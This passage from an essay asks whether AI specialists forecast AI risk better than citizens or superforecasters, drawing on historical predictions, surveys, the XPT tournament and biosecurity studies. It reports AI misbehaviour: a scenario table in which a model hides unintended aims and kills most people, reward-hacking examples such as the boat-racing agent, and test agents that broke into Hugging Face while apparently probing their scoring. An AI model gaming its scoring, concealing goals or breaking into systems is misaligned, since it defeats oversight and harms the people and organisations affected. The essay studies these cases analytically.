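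The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the groups' diversity did explain the simulated results, even though Hong and Page had formed the groups at random. Hong and Page had given neighbouring solutions unrelated values, so skill on one problem was little help with the next. In the same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues made the values vary more smoothly and found that skill then carried over to similar problems, and groups of the best performers could beat random groups. The case for mixed groups therefore depends partly on whether expertise carries over from known problems to new ones, which specialists and their critics also dispute about AI.

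Even on its own terms, the theorem applies to only part of AI risk. It requires everyone to recognise a better solution when they see one. That is plausible when a panel is listing ways an AI system could cause harm. A nurse might point out that a hospital would keep using a faulty system because switching it off would stop admissions, and a safety researcher could see at once that this mattered. But if one member puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and another at 10%, no one can see which figure is better. Karger and colleagues report that four months of argument in the XPT barely moved specialists or superforecasters towards each other.

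Diversity can also make an average of several forecasts more accurate. In Tetlock's study, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. But a varied group of specialists gets this benefit too, so averaging alone does not justify adding laypeople.

### Expertise in part of a question

Tetlock's follow-up study gives the best support for a partial advantage. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and generalists to predict events up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 the outcomes were known. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

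*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports how well forecasters ranked countries by their chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' lead was larger on distant forecasts than on near ones. Building a bomb takes years of preparation and special materials, which may be why knowledge of weapons programmes still helped with distant forecasts.

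This is evidence that expertise can help with forecasts over decades, but Tetlock and colleagues list serious weaknesses in the study, including small samples and little time for forecasters to think. They also rescored the forecasts under alternative histories. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The specialists therefore scored better partly because no nuclear war happened. Forecasters who give AI catastrophe a low probability have the same advantage as long as none occurs.

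In a 2002 paper and their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. A machine-learning researcher who designs training methods has contributory expertise. A policy researcher who has spent years talking to such people may have interactional expertise without being able to train a model.

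Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent about three decades studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, but had never done their work. He and a physicist in the field each answered seven questions about it, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven of the nine could not decide, and the other two picked Collins. The test was small and didn't measure forecasting, but it suggests that people can learn to discuss a technical subject at a high level without practising it.

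The distinction supports citizens' panels less than it may seem to. Collins needed years among physicists, while a panel has only days or weeks. Its members can learn enough to follow an argument and ask good questions, but usually not enough to notice what a witness has left out. Collins and Evans also warned against treating everybody as a technical expert. They would leave technical questions to people with relevant experience and political ones to the public.

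But relevant experience does not always come with a credential. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists advised the sheep farmers there. The scientists made mistakes because they ignored what the farmers knew about local grazing and the behaviour of their flocks. Collins and Evans regard the farmers as experts without certificates rather than as laypeople. By the same reasoning, a retired civil servant on a citizens' panel may be the expert on how ministers would handle an AI emergency, while a machine-learning researcher with no experience of government is a layperson on that subject.

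### One catastrophe scenario, step by step

How much this matters depends on how much of the risk is technical. One way to check is to examine *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, a race between American and Chinese developers leads to human extinction. The table breaks that story into steps and lists the main kinds of knowledge needed to judge each one.

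| Step in the scenario | Knowledge needed to judge it |
|---|---|
| A leading American developer's AI systems take over its programming and speed up its research | Machine learning; economics, for how far a shortage of computing power would slow the research |
| China steals one of the developer's most advanced models | Computer security, espionage and relations between the two states |
| A later model acquires aims its developer did not intend, and hides them | Machine learning, above all AI safety research |
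| Staff find evidence of this, the press reports it, and a committee of executives and officials decides to carry on | Politics, company management and how institutions handle warnings |
| The government relies on the systems more and more, and they direct the rapid building of robots and factories | Economics, industry and military procurement |
| The American and Chinese systems negotiate a deal that both governments accept | International relations; machine learning, for whether the systems would cooperate |
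| The systems kill most people with biological weapons | Biology and public health; AI safety research, for why the systems would do it |

Machine learning matters most for two of the seven steps and plays a part in two others. This is only one scenario, and counting steps doesn't show how important each one is. If models never acquire hidden aims, this version of the catastrophe can't happen, however badly governments behave. If terrorists instead used an AI system to make a weapon, biology and policing would matter more and the model's own aims would matter less.

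A rough calculation shows how specialists could be much better than laypeople on the technical steps but only somewhat better on the final estimate. Suppose laypeople are typically off by a factor of three on the technical steps taken together, and by another factor of three on the remaining steps. If the two errors are independent, their overall estimate is typically off by a factor of about 4.7. If specialists are off by a factor of only 1.5 on the technical steps but do no better than laypeople on the rest, their overall estimate is typically off by a factor of about 3.2. Even perfect technical knowledge would only reduce that to three.

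The figures are invented, and the advantage would be larger if most of the uncertainty were technical. For example, someone who thinks institutions would almost certainly fail to contain a dangerous system is mainly uncertain about whether developers will build one, which specialists are best placed to judge. But the belief that institutions would fail that reliably is itself a political judgement.

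Dividing a catastrophe into steps also creates errors. Tetlock asked some of his experts about the possible break-up of Canada, then had them give probabilities for many detailed scenarios. According to Jason Collins, these probabilities should have added up to 1 but came to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. When the experts scaled the figures back to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. A vivid story about AI could lead both specialists and citizens to overestimate the risk in the same way.

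Working out how an annual risk adds up over time takes another skill. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts: some people add the annual risks and get 100%, and others average them and get 1%. Knowing how a model works doesn't prevent either mistake.

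### Where the three positions disagree on the facts

People can agree on what AI specialists know and still disagree about whether knowing how AI systems fail makes their probability estimates more accurate when no outcome ever corrects them. Defenders of specialists think it does, while sceptics expect it to make specialists more confident instead. Those who expect a partial advantage think this knowledge helps only with the technical parts of an estimate, so they expect a larger advantage if the main uncertainty is about what AI systems will do than if it is about how people will respond.

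They also disagree about how much of this knowledge specialists can pass on in a few days of testimony. The more a panel can learn from its witnesses, the smaller the specialists' advantage over briefed citizens will be.

Existing evidence is most useful for settling whether specialists predict even the technical part well. All but the most thorough sceptics would expect AI researchers to predict progress in their own field more accurately than outsiders do. If they don't, the case for a partial advantage loses its strongest support, and the case for a general advantage is even weaker.

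## How past predictions by AI researchers turned out

AI researchers have made public predictions about their field since the 1950s, and many are now old enough to check. Most are about what machines would be able to do, and the predictions of harm are vaguer.

### Early predictions, checked at source

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The predictions appeared in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of an address Simon gave in November 1957, and are reprinted in a blog post, Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The chess prediction took forty years to come true, with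 IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997. The other three had not clearly come true by 1967 either, although the music prediction is arguable.

Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced many early predictions about AI to the original texts. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would outdo human scientists by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Both men knew more about AI than almost anyone else at the time, but their predictions were wrong by decades.

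Some of the most quoted predictions are less damning in context. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work and in jobs that involve dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor was able to explore the moon.

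The optimists may also have been unrepresentative. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. No computer had done so by 2022, so more than half of the respondents gave dates that were too early, but the largest group was right. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* takes the survey as a sign that researchers gave up their early optimism fairly quickly.

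Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known wrong prediction of recent years. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software can now read some kinds of scan about as well as specialists, but hospitals still need radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His expertise covered image recognition, but the need to train radiologists also depends on their other work, who is liable for a missed tumour and how many scans doctors order.

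### Outsiders who doubted the researchers

A few people outside the field judged its prospects better than its founders did. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, said he was no expert on computers and then described the limits of existing programs. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Marvin Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read printed letters faster than a person. He also thought it possible but unlikely that the same machine, with more memory, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. A smartphone from 2015 was about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

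The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed criticism. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research institute, hired him to assess Newell and Simon's programme and published his report over their objections. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that programmers could capture only two. He argued that progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. He thought early successes had misled researchers into assuming that harder tasks differed from easy ones only in complexity.

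Dreyfus was right that the AI methods of the 1960s would stall. They relied on explicit rules for manipulating symbols, which worked poorly for handling ambiguity and for anything people do without conscious reasoning. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading Dreyfus's report he found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly responded to the report and often misrepresented it when they did.

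But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument showed only that it was impossible with the programming methods of the time. Neural networks, which learn from examples, now do much of what he thought required a different kind of machine, and they run on digital computers. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, notes that he did not anticipate that researchers would move away from the symbolic methods he criticised. A layperson who relied on him would have been right about AI in 1975 but badly wrong by 2020.

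Dreyfus was not a typical outsider either. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive, since Taube never explained why the theorem would not rule out intelligent brains as well. *AI prediction case study 2* concludes that rejecting Dreyfus in 1965 would have been a mistake, but so would accepting outsiders' predictions in general, because most of them are wrong. It argues that the computer scientists should at least have become less certain.

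Muehlhauser also guessed what he would have believed at the time. He thinks that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their hopes. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He could not set aside what he knew about the following fifty years, but his guess suggests that informed laypeople's conclusions depend on how long they study and which specialists they hear. A citizens' panel that had heard only the field's most famous researchers in 1961 would have heard mostly optimism.

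### Predictions of human-level AI

Most predicted dates for human-level AI have not arrived yet, but researchers have looked for patterns in the predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. They classed 62 of the 95 as expert and 33 as non-expert, and 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts added any value in predicting the date.

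That conclusion would help sceptics of expertise considerably, but it rests on a mistaken comparison. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found that the dataset did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how each predictor arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one option. It could therefore class an expert who gave reasons as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts as an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

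Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of the predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% put it 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% put it more than 75 years ahead. The corresponding figures were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, 47% and 20% for futurists, and 13% and 50% for everyone else. The people working on human-level AI expected it soonest, but each group had very few predictions, and the differences do not show who was more accurate.

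The sample was also far from random. In a version of the dataset with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) adds that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so publicly. It estimates that selection for optimists could make the median predicted date about two decades earlier.

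Predictions of human-level AI cluster around twenty years ahead, and researchers are often mocked for this. The mockery is fair for predictions made in the 1960s. But a 2010 prediction that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away points to a date between 2025 and 2035, which no longer looks foolish given recent progress.

### The 2016 survey, task by task

A better test uses narrower tasks and asks everyone the same kind of question. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machine-learning researchers each made forecasts for four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32, which included folding laundry, writing simple computer programs and winning the World Series of Poker. Some gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as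 feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Levermore scored the first kind of answer in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey, a cutoff he chose to allow a year for a laboratory to do the work. He judged that 10 had been done.

| Chance the researchers gave | Number of tasks | Judged met by February 2023 |
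|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace, and the tasks they thought likelier did happen more often. Levermore calculates that their Brier score, where lower is better, would have risen from 0.21 to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. He also shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks and got 0.31, which is worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles on his method. The gap between that average and the actual 0.21 suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, even though they barely beat a forecast that gave every task the same probability, equal to the share of tasks that came true.

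These scores depend more on Levermore's judgements of which tasks had been met than their decimals imply. He thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15, partly because laboratories may have had unpublished results. Some of the published results are also open to argument. In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set, but Levermore marked the task of outperforming professional testers on all Atari games as unmet. If he had counted it as met, the researchers' score would have been 0.025 worse, because they had given it a low chance. Two such changes would take the score to about 0.26, which is worse than saying 50% every time, and would make the researchers' forecasts of progress look too cautious instead of about right.

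Levermore thought his rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it matters less. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted their forecast for early 2023 as 10%, although they presumably meant something higher. Drawing a straight line between the stated points instead gives a score of about 0.22 on the same judgements, so the rounding did not make the researchers look worse than they were. The higher probabilities improve the score on tasks that happened but worsen it on tasks that did not.

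Researchers predicted the overall pace of AI progress better than they predicted which areas would advance fastest. Levermore judged that AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Of the ten milestones he judged AI had met, four involved answering questions or writing simple programs. No robot had met the milestones for folding laundry, assembling LEGO or outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres.

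### The tasks that researchers thought furthest away

Some of the largest errors came after Levermore's cut-off. One task was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Another was to come up with and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, routinely and without help. The median researcher expected an even chance of the first after 35 years and of the second after 50, which Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists as 2051 and 2066. Researchers who were asked for probabilities instead gave each task a 5% chance within ten years, by 2026.

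The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems. The best human score was 90. The company tested the model after the contest and let it use far more computation than an ordinary user would, so the conditions were not the same. Even so, AI took about nine years to do a task that researchers had expected to take 35.

Predictions about research mathematics are harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the others could contain errors. Producing these manuscripts comes close to the task in the survey, but mathematicians have not had time to decide how many of the results belong in a top journal, or how much the model did alone.

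It is fairer to count these two errors as one large mistake, because anyone who underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics would get both wrong. The events were therefore not independent, and the 1 in 400 chance of two independent 5% events both happening does not apply. Still, the researchers underestimated progress in their own field, whereas Simon and Minsky had overestimated it. Someone who had learned from the 1960s to add a few decades to every expert prediction would have made the mistake worse.

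Researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people. The report also says that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts it would need to check its calibration.

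### Warnings and reassurances about harm

Nobody appears to have scored predictions of harm the way Levermore scored the 32 tasks. Selective examples can make AI researchers look either foolish or far-sighted, so a fair sample has to include both warnings and reassurances, including some that proved right and some that proved wrong.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Many researchers thought the company was exaggerating. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The critics were right about GPT-2, but the kind of misuse OpenAI described came later, with better models. In May 2024 the company said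 it had closed accounts that five covert influence campaigns were using to write posts and articles, and that none of the campaigns had gained a meaningful audience through its services. On this evidence, OpenAI correctly predicted what people would try but overestimated how well it would work.

Warnings about the 2024 elections were less accurate. Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, said in late 2023 that he expected a tsunami of misinformation, though he added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. Some AI deception did occur, such as the automated calls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. But Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan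 Turing Institute, which studied elections in Britain and Europe that year, found no evidence that AI content had changed a result. AI content may have had effects that went undetected, but there was no misinformation on the scale Etzioni expected.

The people who forecast an election crisis were broadly right that convincing fakes would be cheap to make by 2024, but wrong about what the fakes would add to a campaign, which depends on voters and political tactics. Much of the harm from deepfakes was outside elections. Deeptrace, a company that tracked them, reported in 2019 that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic.

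AI safety researchers did better with a warning about how systems would behave. In the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues described reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Later that year, OpenAI showed that a program trained on a boat-racing game had learned to score about 20% more than human players by circling a lagoon and collecting points instead of finishing the race, even though it crashed and caught fire along the way.

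Safety researchers warned that AI systems would exploit the way they were scored, and the problem persisted as systems improved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. This is close to what the researchers had predicted, although seeking information about a scoring system is not quite the same as exploiting it. They deserve credit for predicting the mechanism, which was surprising. But they gave no date, frequency or level of damage, so their prediction could hardly have been proved wrong, and it is weak evidence of how well they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

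Some machine-learning researchers also offered reassurances in the 2016 survey. The survey asked how much public concern about AI came from misunderstandings of the research, and 74 researchers described the misunderstandings they thought most important. According to AI Impacts, 13 said people underestimated how far away human-level AI was, while only 2 said people overestimated it. Another 11 objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and 5 objected to the idea that it would go outside its programming.

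The complaint about distance can't be scored because human-level AI has no agreed definition, but it looks less plausible now that researchers themselves expect such systems much sooner. The complaint about programming was correct in a narrow sense, because the agents in July 2026 did what their training had made them likely to do. But a layperson who worried in 2016 that AI systems might do harmful things nobody had told them to do had a legitimate concern. Many researchers knew this too. In the same survey, two thirds rated the danger of machines pursuing badly specified goals as at least a moderately important problem.

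## Specialists, superforecasters and the public on questions now resolved

To find out whether AI specialists forecast better than non-specialists, somebody has to ask both groups the same questions at about the same time, then wait for the outcomes. The XPT is the largest attempt to do this for threats to humanity.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, roughly half specialists and half superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the specialists typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. Thirty-two specialised in AI, and the others worked on nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or threats to humanity in general.

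Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists, and everyone argued again and revised their forecasts. In the last stage, each merged team read a summary of another team's arguments.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so specialists had a reason to share useful knowledge. Tetlock's political experts, by contrast, had answered anonymously and had no prizes to win.

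The discussions make the results harder to interpret, because each group could learn from the other. If the two groups ended up equally accurate, the specialists may still have started out more accurate and helped the other group improve. That would be encouraging for citizens' panels.

### Accuracy across all subjects

The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 concerned AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), other signs of AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

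The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations of individual scores. If accuracy follows a bell curve, someone that far above the middle does better than about 57% of participants. The gap was not statistically significant, but a test with 38 questions could easily miss a modest difference in skill.

The specialists' scores in this comparison came from questions in their own fields, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Their knowledge therefore had a fair chance to help, but they had no measurable lead over generalists who were good at forecasting.

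Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the two simple rules, "no change" and trend extrapolation. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That improvement was more than five times the largest gap between groups, so combining forecasts helped much more than belonging to either group. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

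Specialists and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, but both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. The specialists made the larger errors on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. On AI, the superforecasters made the larger error.

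### The AI questions

The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI systems went on to achieve.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
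| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute calls these specialists "domain experts", meaning people answering questions in their own field. On AI questions they were most likely the tournament's AI specialists. The organisers recruited from think tanks as well as laboratories and universities, so the group probably included safety and policy researchers, and its results can't be credited to machine-learning researchers alone.

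This is the clearest evidence that AI specialists forecast AI better than skilled generalists do. On average, the specialists assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual results as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters had spent months discussing AI with people who expected faster progress, but remained much more doubtful. Adopting the specialists' figures would have improved their forecasts on all four tests.

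But the specialists did badly too. Their 8.6% forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.84 (lower is better), compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The median specialist expected an AI system to win Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in July 2025, enough for a gold medal.

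The four results, like the two mathematics tasks in the 2016 survey, are not independent tests, because anyone inclined to expect fast progress in language models would have done well on all four.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI specialists generally expected AI capabilities to arrive somewhat sooner than other participants did, and thought very large economic growth more likely. Specialists also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. So the AI specialists may have done better because they understood the technology, or because people tend to expect a lot from their own field and AI happened to advance quickly. We can't tell which from four questions about one technology.

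Specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about AI risk for decades, will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave it 1%. The result will help a little in comparing the two groups.

### What the public's score measures

The institute also compared participants with a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This comparison comes closest of all the forecasting evidence to supporting the competence objection, because it sets specialists against ordinary people and the difference is large.

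The superforecasters did as well as the specialists, so the public's low score can't be due only to a lack of specialist knowledge. Tournament participants also had four months, prizes, teammates and arguments to read. The institute's summaries describe the public sample only as educated, and mention no briefing, team discussion or questioning of specialists. Tournament participants had volunteered for months of forecasting, so they were probably more interested in the subject and more comfortable with probabilities than the public. The gap of 1.82 combines differences in ability, knowledge, effort and preparation, and the scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

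The gap is measured in standard deviations, which depend on how much the participants' accuracy varied. If nearly all of them were about equally accurate, someone could be far behind them in standard deviations with forecasts that were only somewhat worse. The figure also covers all the resolved subjects, so it doesn't show how much worse the public was at forecasting AI.

Forecasts on more ordinary subjects suggest that the public's disadvantage extends well beyond AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests forecasters and AI systems on questions about politics, economics and other events. An Arabic version of Harford's column *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives superforecasters a score of 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8, where higher is better. Most of the questions require no knowledge of neural networks, so the difference presumably comes from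 skill and effort.

We can't learn from the XPT how much of the gap briefing and discussion would close, which is the important question for a citizens' panel. In a fair test, briefed citizens, specialists and superforecasters would work on the same questions for the same length of time.

Software may also reduce the disadvantage. Harford puts the best AI systems built for forecasting at 68.8, almost level with superforecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute now considers such systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on its test, but warns that success in recent tournaments does not prove the two are equal. A panel could consult one of these systems on short-range questions, though on AI risk it would have to consider whether to trust a forecast from the technology it was judging.

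### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started a smaller series of tests a year before the XPT. In August 2021 his group paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The participants, mostly experienced forecasters rather than AI researchers, predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years.

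The first results came in June 2022. The forecasters had expected the best score on MATH to rise from about 7% to 13%, but it reached 50%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they had expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%. They were close on a test of recognising actions in videos, where they had expected 73% and the result was 75%. On a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate tampering, they had expected 70% and the result was 67%.

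The generalists' forecast for MATH was poor, but Steinhardt wrote that he had expected even less progress than they had, and he thought the typical machine-learning researcher expected less than he did. These were his impressions, since he had not submitted forecasts to the contest. If he was right, the generalists would have beaten machine-learning researchers in a 2021 contest.

Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for the following year. When the results for June 2023 were in, he compared his forecasts with those from Hypermind, the XPT and Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join. He ranked Metaculus and himself highest, followed by the XPT's AI specialists, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The exact order means little because he was assessing his own forecasts alongside the others and the comparison covered few benchmarks.

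It does agree with the institute's later finding that the XPT's AI specialists forecast AI better than its superforecasters did. But the Metaculus result complicates the case for specialists. Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, and some work in AI, but many are amateurs who follow the subject closely. Together they at least matched a specialist who had spent two years studying how to forecast these benchmarks. Part of their success came from combining many forecasts, which a citizens' panel could also do.

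### AI and biological risk

Benchmarks measure what AI systems can do on a test. Two studies of biological risk addressed harm more directly by also examining whether those abilities would help someone make a dangerous virus. Their specialists were experts in biology and biosecurity (the prevention of dangerous outbreaks), not AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 such specialists and 22 superforecasters. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and then how various advances in AI would change that chance.

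The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI systems had probably also reached another of the listed capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

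Specialists and superforecasters therefore made much the same mistake. Knowing how hard virology is may not help someone predict when a language model will pass a test in it. The forecast also affected the assessment of danger, because anyone who accepted both the specialists' figures and the model's passing result would have had to raise their estimate of the annual risk fivefold.

A later trial tested whether models of that period could help beginners do the laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three most important were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. All the novices could use the internet, and one of the two groups could also use several language models, some with their safeguards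 removed. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts and results:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
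|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity specialists' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The 15 most accurate forecasters on a wider set of questions about the trial were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity specialists. The virologists knew the laboratory work best, but none were in this group. They may have been so familiar with the tasks that they underestimated how hard beginners would find them.

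About five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other, so chance could have moved the percentages by several points, but it could hardly explain the difference between 5% and the virologists' 40%. However, the differences between the forecaster groups were not statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one trial.

Forecasters underestimated how soon a model would match virologists on a written test, but overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory trial. Even a correct forecast of test scores can therefore give a wrong idea of the danger. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much newer ones would help.

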